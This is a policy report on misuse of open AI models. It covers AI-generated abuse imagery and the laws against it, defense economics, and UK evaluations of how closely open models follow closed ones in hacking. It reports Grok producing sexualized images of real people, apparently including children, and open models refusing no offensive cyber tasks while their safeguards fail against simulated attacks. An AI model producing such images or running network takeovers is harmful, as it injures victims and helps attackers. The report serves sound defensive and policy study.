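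The first view is harder to apply when the child depicted does not exist. In 2002, the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-made images that involved no real child, partly because making them had no victim. AI complicates that reasoning because offenders can train models on photographs of real abuse, which victimizes the survivors again, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). The foundation's analysts often recognize an image as synthetic only because they know the child it imitates. Police may therefore search for a child who was never in danger, and an abuser may claim that a genuine recording is AI-generated.

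### Identifying strangers and guessing private traits

Text might also do harm as soon as a model produces it. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues gave language models people's Reddit posts and asked them to infer traits such as location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. If someone uses an open model to correctly infer from a stranger's posts that the stranger is gay or ill, the stranger has lost control of a secret even if nobody publishes it.

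This is a weaker example of harm done when the model produces its output, because much of the damage still depends on what the person does with the answer, such as stalking the stranger or telling an employer. Laws against harassment and discrimination apply to those acts. A wrong guess may harm nobody until someone acts on it.

Defenders can also limit the data available to the model. Identifying an unknown face usually requires a large collection of labeled photographs, and a regulator can act against the company that runs one. Websites can make it harder to collect a user's whole posting history. But posts that someone has already copied can still be analyzed, and later open models may infer more from them.

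Restricting inputs is harder for sexual images, because an ordinary photograph is enough to make one. British authorities have urged parents to keep pictures of their children off social media or share them only with private groups, according to *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed* (2026). Doing so may reduce the number of attempts, but a child's classmates can still take photographs.

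### What the Internet Watch Foundation has found

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and gets it removed, publishes the most detailed regular figures. It identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, 14% more than in 2024, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026). The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443. Of those videos, 65% fell into the most severe category under British law, compared with 43% of the non-AI videos the charity handled.

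Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%, 2026 Half-Year Figures Top Entire*, reports 6,310 images in the first half of 2026, against 4,512 in all of 2025, which is the widely reported 40% rise. But the earlier figures imply about 7,000 AI items in 2024, nearly all of them still images, so the number of still images apparently fell by about a third in 2025 before rising again.

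Children are also reporting more fakes of themselves. Report Remove, a service the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) runs with the helpline Childline, received 420 reports of suspected faked imagery in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. The IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves say* (2026) explains that the child decides whether to call an image fake and the category includes ordinary photo editing. Analysts confirmed that 268 of the 420 reports included illegal material.

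These figures count what people found or reported, so they exclude images that never left their maker's computer. AI material is still a small share of the abuse material the IWF handles. Other organizations' counts can measure something different. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, but according to Bloomberg, most came from Amazon, which had found existing abuse images in data it collected to train AI.

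None of these counts separates open models from closed ones, and the second *International AI Safety Report* notes that there is still only limited systematic data on how common and severe such misuse is. The rise in video does suggest that a new release could add the most risk if it makes realistic video easy for the first time. Another open model that makes convincing still images may add little, because such models have been public for years and cannot be recalled.

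### Grok and other hosted services

The largest public scandal over such images involved a hosted service. Around the start of 2026, users of the social media platform X used its AI model, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Its count included images of people in underwear or swimwear, so many of the images may have been legal.

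X could respond because it controlled the service, and it blocked such edits in countries where they are illegal, according to The Christian Institute's *UK Govt to criminalise ‘disgusting’ AI-generated nudes*. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation and could fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. PYMNTS reported that Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, told Parliament that platforms hosting such images "must be held accountable, including X".

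The Grok controversy is evidence that a closed model can do great harm when its operator doesn't restrict it. It isn't evidence about open models, and it doesn't make them safer by comparison. X later restricted Grok, but nobody can restrict every copy of an open model, so an open image model adds more risk than a comparison with Grok in early January might suggest.

Some harm belongs to both categories. Nudification services are websites and apps that turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, and their operators can run an open model on their own servers. Authorities can shut down the hosted service that customers use, but the operator still has the weights and can open another site under a new name.

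### Generation on a personal computer

When someone makes an image at home with an open model, no developer can refuse the request or close the account. The image does not pass through a mail server that could filter it, and it is not on a platform that could take it down. The victim may not know that there is anything to report.

Although Kapoor and colleagues saw little hope of stopping the spread of image models in general, they considered it feasible to act against models tailored to produce sexual images and against distribution of those images. But the Internet Watch Foundation warns that someone can tailor a general model to imitate a particular child in as little as 15 minutes, using about 20 pictures.

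A phone or computer could in principle check images itself. The Internet Watch Foundation wants software that blocks nudity on teenagers' phones, which could stop a child from taking or receiving a nude picture. The software would not affect an adult offender who chooses what to install on their own computer.

### Cleaning the training data

Developers can make a model less able to produce abusive images by removing such images from its training data. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding more than 3,000 suspected abuse images in LAION-5B, a public list of billions of web images that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion. LAION, the organization that made the list, withdrew it and published a cleaned version the following year. Models trained on the earlier version remained in circulation.

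Removing illegal images from the training data may not be enough, because a model can combine what it learns from lawful pictures of children and of adults. The child-safety organization Thorn therefore recommends that developers keep pictures of children separate from adult sexual content in training. The model then loses some legitimate uses. When Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0 in 2022, many users complained and stayed with the older version.

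Cleaning the training data does more for an open model than refusal training, because switching off refusals doesn't give a user an ability the model never learned. The user can still train the model on new images, but this takes effort and a collection of suitable ones. For abuse material, possessing that collection is usually already a serious crime.

A developer also needs to know whether the cleaning worked, but testing a model for this ability could break the law. The British government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes a power to let approved organizations possess abuse-image generators for purposes such as testing. These tests are especially valuable before an open release, while the developer can still change or withhold the model.

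### Model-hosting sites and nudification services

Specialized models usually spread through a few popular websites, where defenders can act. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Will Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute counted nearly 35,000 downloadable models built to imitate identifiable people. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times, and 96% of the models depicted women. Not every download led to a sexual image, but many of the models were advertised for that use.

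Civitai, the site that hosted most of them, banned models of real people in May 2025 after pressure from payment companies. Payments had also been the weak point of the spam trade. But within two months, the news site 404 Media reported that users had copied more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. Removal still makes such models harder for casual users to find, so it probably reduces attempts, but it does not affect copies people already have.

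British law now gives hosting sites a stronger reason to act. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to make, adapt or supply a tool for creating fake intimate images, punishable by up to three years in prison. The offense also covers the operators of nudification services. A site that unknowingly hosts a user's tool is protected only if it removes the tool promptly after learning of it.

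The law's effect on developers of general open image models is less clear. The test is whether a reasonable person would consider that the developer made or supplied the model for this use, which probably excludes most general models. A developer can also avoid conviction by proving that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent non-consensual images. Courts may have to decide whether safeguards that users can easily remove are enough.

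Nudification services are easier to disrupt than private use because they need customers, web hosting and usually a way to take payments. In 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 such sites, which together had received more than 200 million visits in six months. Several later went offline. Some users who didn't know how to run a model themselves may have stopped, while others could move to a new site or learn to run one.

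### Laws against creating, supplying and sharing

The main US and British laws apply at different stages:

| Law | What it makes a crime | Stage | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | Publishing intimate images without consent, including AI fakes, or threatening to | Distribution and threats | In force since May 2025, with platform duties since May 19, 2026 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, section 138 | Creating a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or asking someone to | Creation | In force since February 6, 2026 |
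| UK Crime and Policing Act 2026, section 99 | Making, adapting or supplying a tool for fake intimate images | Tools | In force since June 29, 2026 |
| UK Crime and Policing Act 2026, section 72 | Making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool for child abuse images | Tools | Passed, but not in force as of late August 2026 |

The Take It Down Act largely reflects the view that harm comes from distribution. It does not punish someone who makes a fake image of an adult and keeps it private, though separate federal law bans explicit images altered to show an identifiable child. Platforms that host users' content must remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted, and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these duties. But the victim first has to find the image, and a slightly altered copy may require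 another request.

Britain treats creating a non-consensual intimate image as a wrong in itself. Parliament approved the creation offense in 2025, but it did not take effect until the Grok controversy prompted ministers to act, according to Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026). The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* brought it into force. Asking an acquaintance to make such an image is also a crime, even if the person asking has never used an AI model.

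The tool offenses differ on whether they cover private possession. Section 99 does not, so keeping a ready-made nudification program at home is not an offense under it. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* would make it an offense to possess a child-abuse image generator, punishable by up to five years in prison. Police who find such a model on a suspect's computer would not have to prove that the suspect had used it. Some news reports say this offense is already in force, but the government's published text of the Act still marked it as not in force in late August.

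These laws can deter private creation, which filters and platforms cannot do. How well they deter it depends partly on whether people expect to be caught. Police are most likely to discover a private image when they seize a device for another reason, or when its maker shares it or threatens someone. People who make child abuse material face a real risk of being caught, since British police arrest nearly 1,000 people a month for online child sexual abuse of all kinds. It is too early to judge the risk for people who make images of adults, because the Home Office's guidance for police on the tool offense, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), appeared only in October.

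Deterrence probably works better on a student who would otherwise do it as a joke than on a committed offender who already hides other crimes. Deterrence also depends on people knowing the law. British law extends the tool offenses to UK nationals and companies that act abroad, but a foreign developer who uploads a model anonymously has little to fear from British police.

### Help for victims

Support for victims cannot undo the creation of an image, but it can limit how far the image spreads and how much power an extortionist has. A child who contacts Report Remove can speak to a Childline counselor while analysts turn the picture into a hash, a digital fingerprint that lets platforms recognize copies without storing the picture. Analysts also ask websites to take down copies already online. Faked imagery appeared in 21% of reports to the service in 2025, according to the Internet Watch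 Foundation's *Analysis of Report Remove*. Adults can use StopNCII, which coordinates removal across participating platforms in a similar way.

More platforms are having to cooperate. In November 2026, Ofcom extended hash matching for child abuse images to more sites, including pornography services, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*. The Crime and Policing Act introduces a 48-hour takedown duty for intimate images, with personal criminal liability for those who fail to comply, according to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* (2026). The *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* lists a measure that will let courts order people convicted of intimate image abuse to delete the images.

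Hash matching works well for a photograph that thousands of people repost, but less well for newly generated AI images, because a new image has no fingerprint on any list until someone finds and reports it. A single report can help platforms block all 1,000 copies of one image, but if an offender uses an open model to make 1,000 different images of the same person, the victim or an analyst may have to find each one.

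## Is a defense as strong as its weakest member or its best one?

One team that designs a good vaccine can serve the whole world, while one careless DNA supplier can sell an attacker what every other supplier refused to make. Most defenses against AI misuse involve both kinds of work, beginning with a problem that one good team can solve and ending with a task that thousands of people or companies must carry out. Open models let more teams work on the problem, among attackers as well as defenders, but they do little to help those people and companies carry out the task.

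### Sum, minimum and maximum

Economists call something a public good if people benefit from it whether or not they helped to provide it. In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that people's contributions to a public good do not always add up. If n people make efforts x₁ to xₙ, their total protection X may follow any of these rules:

- **Sum:** X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- **Weakest link:** X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
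- **Best shot:** X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* retells Hirshleifer's example of a weakest link, a low-lying island called Anarchia. Each inhabitant builds a dike along one stretch of the coast, and the whole island floods once the sea rises above the lowest dike. If nine dikes are three meters high and the tenth is one meter, they protect everybody against a rise of only one meter. If a city instead has several walls and only the highest matters, its defense follows the best-shot rule.

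Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, worked out how much effort self-interested people would put in under each rule. Under the sum and best-shot rules, the person who gains most per dollar of effort does all the work, and the others free-ride, benefiting without contributing. Under the weakest-link rule, the person who gains least per dollar sets the level for everyone, because extra effort by anyone else would be wasted.

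For example, suppose a bank and a small shop share a payment system that fails with probability e^(−X), where X depends on how much effort each puts into protecting it. Each unit of effort costs $1,000, and a failure would cost the bank $100,000 and the shop $5,000. If X is the sum of their efforts, the bank buys 4.6 units, the shop buys none, and the chance of failure is 1%. If X is the smaller of their efforts, the shop buys only 1.6 units and the bank gains nothing by buying more than that, so the chance of failure is 20% and the bank's expected loss from failure is $20,000.

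Varian concluded that as groups grow, systems become more reliable under the sum rule and less reliable under the weakest-link rule. A new member may find protection unusually easy, which helps under the sum rule, or unusually hard, which hurts under the weakest-link rule.

People in a weakest-link group have little reason to free-ride, since their own neglect hurts them too. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found in experiments that people free-rode least under this rule and most under the best-shot rule. But large groups can still fail because people expect others to fall short.

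Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* reviews experiments in which players chose an effort from 1 to 7. Everyone earned the most if they all chose 7, but a player who chose 7 did badly if anyone else chose 1. By the fifth round, both players were still choosing 7 in 86% of pairs, while all seven groups of 14 to 16 players had someone choosing 1.

Weber then ran a version in which each player earned 90 cents if everyone chose 7, but a player who chose 7 lost 30 cents if anyone else chose 1. Some groups started as pairs and gradually added newcomers who had seen the earlier results. Several of these groups grew to 12 players without falling to the lowest level. No group managed this when it started at 12 or when newcomers had not seen the earlier results. The DNA suppliers' consortium also started small, with five companies and a common protocol. Unlike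 Weber's players, though, a supplier that stays outside the consortium may lose nothing when others suffer.

### Forty suppliers and forty research teams

Suppose each of 40 DNA suppliers has a 95% chance of screening its orders properly, independently of the others. All 40 do so only about 13% of the time (0.95^40), so an attacker has an opening about 87% of the time. Now suppose 40 research teams each have an independent 5% chance of finding a remedy for some threat. At least one succeeds about 87% of the time (1 − 0.95^40).

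The same arithmetic favors the attacker in one case and the defender in the other. For an 87% chance that all 40 suppliers comply, each would have to be about 99.65% reliable.

Real suppliers and research teams are not independent. Suppliers that use the same screening software tend to miss the same sequences. If all 40 suppliers succeeded or failed together, an opening would exist only 5% of the time, but at every supplier at once. Research teams that all relied on the same idea would also succeed or fail together, and their chance of finding a remedy would drop from 87% to 5%. The long search for an HIV vaccine suggests that many teams can meet the same obstacle.

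Compliance of 95% could also mean that 38 of 40 suppliers always screen and two never do. An attacker who knows which two can then always succeed. This is probably closer to reality than each supplier having an independent 95% chance of screening, because companies usually set a policy on whether to screen.

Attackers also choose where to strike. Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe a game in which a defender and an attacker divide limited budgets among n entry points. The side that spends more at a point wins it, and the attacker needs to win only one. The attacker does best by putting everything into one randomly chosen point, while the defender has to cover them all equally. If the defender's budget is D and the attacker's is A, the chance that the system stays secure is:

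1 − nA / (2D) if D is at least nA, and D / (2nA) otherwise

In the model, a defender with ten times the attacker's budget stays secure 95% of the time with one entry point, 75% with five and 12.5% with 40. Each additional entry point helps the attacker as much as another full budget would. The model treats all entry points as equally exposed and equally damaging if breached, which is rarely true of real ones.

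### From invention to deployment

Many defenses follow one rule while people are inventing them and another while people are putting them in place:

| Defense | Invention | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Software patch | Best-shot, since one person's fix can serve every user | Close to weakest-link within a network, where one unpatched machine can let an attacker in |
| DNA screening | Best-shot, since one team's improvement can serve every supplier | Close to weakest-link, since an attacker needs only one supplier that does not screen |
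| Vaccine | Best-shot, since one design can serve the world | Closer to a sum, since each vaccination can also reduce other people's risk |
| Email filtering | Best-shot, since providers can copy a good technique | Concentrated in a few firms, each of which protects its own users |

Finding a particular software flaw is a best-shot task, but securing a whole program is not, since an attacker may need only one of the remaining flaws. An effort such as Project Glasswing can therefore yield thousands of useful discoveries without making the software secure.

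A small group could repair the DNA screening software that had missed AI-redesigned proteins, but every supplier has to use the repaired version. Vaccinating only part of a population still helps, since a country with 60% coverage is usually much safer than one with none. But eradicating a disease requires eliminating it in every country.

Monitoring for outbreaks is partly a weakest-link task and partly a best-shot task. Sandler (2023), in *Global Public Goods*, lists it as weakest-link, and an outbreak that starts in an unmonitored country can spread for weeks before anyone notices. But the first laboratory to identify the virus can warn the whole world.

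Email filtering is easier to improve than DNA screening because a few large mail providers can upgrade the protection of most users without those users having to do anything. A small provider with poor filters leaves its own customers exposed, but it does not weaken the filters at Gmail.

Removing a harmful model from the internet is a weakest-link task for a different reason. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008) note in *Secure or Insure?* that information stays public as long as one computer serving it survives. Anyone who wants to withdraw an open model therefore has to remove every working copy. Civitai's ban on models of real people ran into this problem.

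### More attempts from open models

An open release lets more people attempt tasks that only one of them has to get right. If the number of teams looking for a remedy doubles from 40 to 80, and each has an independent 5% chance of finding one, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 87% to 98%. But the chance that all 40 DNA suppliers comply stays at 13%.

The same rule helps attackers, since one criminal can build an exploit and sell it to many others. Suppose five groups each have a 5% chance of building an attack, and an open model raises the number of groups to 40. The chance that at least one succeeds rises from 23% to 87%. In this example, attackers gain far more than the defenders who went from 40 teams to 80, because the defenders already had many teams trying. If defenders had started with few teams and attackers with many, defenders would have gained more than attackers.

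Open models can still help some weak links. A small DNA supplier could use one to help its staff investigate flagged orders, and a website operator could use one to adapt a patch to an old program, much as the Internet Archive did with Claude. Open models help less when a hospital cannot take a scanner out of use, and not at all when a supplier prefers not to screen orders, because the obstacle is time, money or willingness.

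### Remedies for weak links

**Mandates.** A law can set a minimum that everyone has to meet. Varian recommends a negligence rule, under which one side pays for the other's losses only if it falls below a set standard of care. Making the shop in the earlier example pay for every failure would not work well, because the bank would have no reason to protect its own end. The best standard for the bank and the shop together is about four units each, which reduces the chance of failure from 20% to about 2%. If the shop did less, it would risk owing the bank $100,000, so it would choose to comply.

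Compensation after harm works only if the careless party can pay and someone can prove the neglect in court. No DNA supplier could pay for the damage from a pandemic, so it makes more sense to inspect suppliers and penalize careless ones before any harm occurs, as the screening bill in the US Senate would, than to rely on compensation afterward.

Stronger members may gain by paying to defend weaker ones. Raising both the bank and the shop to four units would cost about $4,700 and reduce the bank's expected loss by about $18,000, so the bank could pay the full cost and still be about $13,000 better off. Sandler recommends similar help for countries that lack the capacity to contribute. But when many countries would benefit, each may wait for another to pay.

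Automatic updates protect people who would never have installed a patch themselves. A central service can go further and replace many separate defenses with one, as a large mail provider does for its customers. In Paarporn and Marden's game, merging 40 entry points into one would raise the defender's chance of staying secure from 12.5% to 95%. But a failure at the central service exposes everyone who relies on it.

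**Separation.** Brooks points out that the careful inhabitants of Anarchia can avoid depending on their neighbors by building dikes all the way around their own land. On a square island divided between two owners, this takes five lengths of dike, while a shared dike around the coast takes only four. With the extra length, neither owner has to trust the other. A hospital takes on similar extra work when it puts old scanners on a separate network.

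**Layers.** An attack that has to pass several defenses in a row fails if any one of them holds, so layers can turn a weakest-link problem into something closer to best-shot. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, gives the chance that at least one of N attempts gets through n layers, each of which fails with probability p:

L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)^N

With three layers that each fail 10% of the time, 100 attempts have about a 10% chance of at least one success. If an open model raises the number of attempts to 1,000, the chance rises to 63%. A fourth such layer brings it back to about 10%, because each added layer offsets a tenfold increase in attempts.

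Adding layers helps less when each layer is weak. In one of Lohn's examples, each layer fails 43% of the time, and ten layers keep the chance of a breach by five attackers at about 0.1%. By the same formula, keeping the chance that low with five million attackers would take about 27 layers. Few organizations could maintain 17 more layers, even though that increase is modest compared with a millionfold rise in attackers.

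The formula assumes that attempts are independent. Today's automated attacks often repeat one technique, so against a given target they usually all fail or all succeed, and running more of them changes little. AI could make each attempt different. Lohn also considers attackers who learn from failure and would eventually break every defense if they weren't detected. Suppose a system has 15 defenses that each take about 20 attempts to break, and defenders have a 5% chance of detecting each attempt. Even with 100,000 attackers, the chance of a breach is below 5%. Raising the chance of detection to 10% lowers the chance of a breach to about one in 100 million.

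But the calculation assumes that defenders remove every attacker they detect and repair whatever the attacker broke. A small hospital may not have the staff to do either. The calculation also assumes that the layers fail independently, which they will not do if an attacker can switch off several of them with one stolen administrator password.

### Finding the weak link

The weakest-link view can make the danger look greater than it is. Billions of people are online and most are careless about security, so the view would seem to imply that criminals rob nearly everyone. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, argues that most people escape being robbed because a criminal must find a vulnerable target, break in and turn the access into money, all for less than the expected gain.

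Suppose one person in 10,000 is worth attacking, and a criminal needs one success in every 20 attempts to make a profit. The criminal must then find a visible sign that is 500 times as common among worthwhile targets as among everyone else. Such signs are rare, so most vulnerable people never face an attack tailored to them. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) similarly argues that someone who attacks large numbers of people at once faces a sum-of-effort defense, because the profit depends on how well the whole population is protected.

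AI weakens this argument by making each attempt cheaper. If the criminal could break even with one success in 2,000 attempts, the sign would have to be only five times as common among worthwhile targets as among others. Herley assumed that criminals could not cheaply research individual victims on a large scale, but AI tools can now write accurate profiles of strangers automatically. Turning stolen access into money remains difficult, so cheaper research does not make every weak target profitable.

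Herley's argument also applies only to attackers who want money. Someone trying to start a pandemic does not need a profit and can approach one DNA supplier after another until one agrees, although each supplier that refuses might report the order.

Many poorly protected members mainly endanger themselves. Grossklags and colleagues model this as a "weakest-target" game, in which the attacker harms only the least-protected player. Each player tries to be slightly better protected than the weakest, and under most conditions they together spend more on protection than is best for the group. Some of that spending only moves the attack to somebody else. Backups avoid this because they reduce the owner's loss without making a neighbor a more attractive target.

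A person who never updates a laptop may lose photographs and savings, but the neighbors stay safe unless criminals use the laptop to attack others. A DNA supplier that does not screen its orders, by contrast, could stay in business while its carelessness harms people on another continent.

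## How much warning does society get before a capability is openly available?

A defense that one team can design in weeks may take years to reach every supplier, factory or country that needs it. Until it does, people are safer if the dangerous capability is not widely available. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that open models matched the hacking ability of the best closed models after four to seven months, and its December results were similar. Developers can patch a browser several times in that period, but it is too short for a factory that updates its machines once a year, for a new vaccine or for a national rule on DNA screening.

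### Toner's case against permanent nonproliferation

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when the best models first demonstrate a capability and when it becomes widely available. People can use this time to prepare for what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do. Toner would start the buffer even earlier if people can clearly forecast the capability.

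Toner was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous models away from malicious actors indefinitely. They would track advanced chips, guard model weights and strengthen safeguards. Toner agrees that AI could make catastrophic attacks easier and that someone will attempt one, but doubts that permanent restrictions could work.

Training the best model gets more expensive every year, while matching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a gaming laptop in a couple of years. A government can therefore follow the most advanced models by watching a few huge clusters, but to contain a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, it has to watch more and more people. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium each year, until inspectors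 had to worry about the traces in ordinary soil. Enforcement would become more invasive and less effective.

Toner therefore supports delaying the spread of a capability, but only to gain time for defense. Better forecasting can also lengthen the buffer by letting defenders start sooner. They could use the time to train infrastructure operators, plan for recovery after large cyberattacks, stockpile protective equipment and expand disease monitoring, and much of this work does not need AI.

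Toner thinks that staying ahead of attackers with better models can be enough in some cases, but only if defenders put those models to use. A two-year-old hacking model can still break into a hospital that has not changed its systems in those two years.

A more serious objection, which Toner accepts, is that the buffer may be too short. Several new threats could arrive together, or someone could find a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Supporters of permanent controls could add that even imperfect restrictions are worth having where one attack could kill millions. Toner replies in part that many of these supporters, when pressed, would settle for delaying open releases by a year or two. The dispute is then about how long governments can delay releases and how much freedom people would lose as a result.

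### The unprotected window

The unprotected window is the time during which a capability is widely available but the defense is not yet in place:

unprotected window = time to deploy the defense − adaptation buffer, or zero if the result is negative

If a capability becomes openly available six months after its first demonstration, and a defense takes ten months from that demonstration to deploy, attackers have four months to use the capability before the defense is in place. Delaying the open release by a month shortens this period as much as deploying the defense a month sooner.

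The time to deploy includes any delay before work begins. If officials spend three months deciding who is responsible, deployment takes 13 months instead of ten, and the window grows from four months to seven.

### AISI's measurement in July 2026

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the buffer by matching each new open model to the earlier closed model that performed most like it, then comparing their release dates. It tested two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, in two ways.

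The models had five attempts at each of 70 narrow security tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking a cipher. The easiest tasks suited people with a technical background but little security experience, while the eight hardest required at least ten years in the field. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex did in February, so it was about four months behind. DeepSeek V4-Pro was about five months behind.

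In "The Last Ones", a model tries to take over a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model released seven months before it.

AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the lag appeared to have since shrunk by several months. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, argued that this matters because most AI policy assumes that a few companies control the dangerous models. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models.

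DeepSeek V4-Pro was also cheaper to use than Opus 4.5. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, at the developers' advertised prices. An attacker who waited five months could therefore make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5.

The measurement covers only two models, and AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks. Those networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI also did not make a special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. But a developer may see a capability in its own tests before it releases a model, which would give anyone it warned more time.

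Other measures do not show a steady decline in the lag. Barry's estimate of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 in cybersecurity is at the upper end of AISI's range. On general ability, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average lag of four months since January 2026, slightly more than the three months Epoch AI found in October 2025. AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other capabilities, and the same lag may not hold for biology.

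### Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

The July figures did not cover any open model comparable to Claude Mythos Preview, whose abilities had jumped sharply in April. Later in July, AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. On 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code, the most serious outcome. The best closed models did so on an average of 20.

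The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, training one model on another's answers, may explain the gap. If a closed model refuses to write exploits, a model trained on its answers has few examples to learn from. If that is the cause, safeguards on closed models also increase the warning society gets, at least until open developers train these skills directly, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

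Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones in April. Kimi K3 later completed it once in ten attempts, and Moonshot planned to publish that model's weights by July 27. Society would therefore have less than four months between the first completion by any model and the release of an open model that could occasionally do the same, although the best closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten. Occasional success may be enough for a criminal with many targets. With an independent 10% chance of breaking into each of ten similar networks, the chance of breaking into at least one is about 65%.

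Kimi K3.1 Pro closed more of the gap. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concluded on December 8 that the lag had "broadly held", while the abilities reaching open models had grown. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on a small company network with up-to-date antivirus software, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version that began outside the network, Kimi succeeded in one of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in none. These differences mean little with so few attempts.

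Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5. Moonshot published the weights a little later, in November, and nobody can withdraw weights once they are public. The model refused none of the tasks.

Neither model could complete Zero Energy, a better-protected network in which AISI had planted no route for an attacker. OpenAI's closed models GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The buffer for that capability has already begun, and if the lag stays the same, an open model could match it around the middle of 2027.

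### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

Developers of open models can lengthen the buffer by releasing a model as a hosted service before publishing its weights. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3, launching the model on August 14, 2026, and publishing the weights on August 28, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026).

Z.ai used the two-week delay to evaluate the model's safety further and make changes to it. 杨 (2026) reported in *智谱发布 GLM-5.3* that Z.ai aimed to limit the model's usefulness for attacks as far as possible while keeping its value for defense. Selected security partners tested it in controlled environments. Subscribers to Z.ai's coding service could use GLM-5.3 from the first day, so the public had access during the delay, but Z.ai could still monitor users and close accounts.

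The changes seem to have achieved little, since the released model's safeguards did not stop Irregular's or Anthropic's simulated attacks. The license requires a safety review only from organizations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer the model as a service, so it will not stop criminals from misusing the model.

The delay could have helped defenders who work quickly. Serious flaws that Anthropic reported to open-source projects took two weeks to patch on average, and Firefox and Chrome ship updates weekly. If a project received a report from Z.ai on launch day, it had a fair chance of publishing a fix before the weights came out. Everyone else also learned from the announcement that a more capable open model was about to arrive.

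Z.ai's two-week delay made little difference to slower defenders. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 129 days before GLM-5.3's launch. If GLM-5.3 was the first open model with comparable skill at building exploits, the delay increased the warning time from 129 days to 143, or by about 11%.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organizations register before using their most capable hacking models. It reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned three days after the launch that open models this skilled would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Brockman may have an interest in saying so, since OpenAI competes with Z.ai, but if he is right, a two-week restriction would be a very small response.

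### One buffer, four defenses

The same amount of warning can be ample for one defense and nearly useless for another. The table applies AISI's range of four to seven months to four defenses. It assumes that work on each defense starts the day a capability is first demonstrated, which is optimistic, and that the lag for cyber capabilities also holds for biology, which nobody has established.

| Defense | Time to deploy | Window with a 4-month buffer | Window with a 7-month buffer |
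|---|---|---|---|
| Browser update | About 3 weeks | None | None |
| Industrial control system, updated at a yearly shutdown | Up to 12 months | Up to 8 months | Up to 5 months |
| New vaccine, first public dose | 11 months | 7 months | 4 months |
| National rule on DNA screening | 29 months | 25 months | 22 months |

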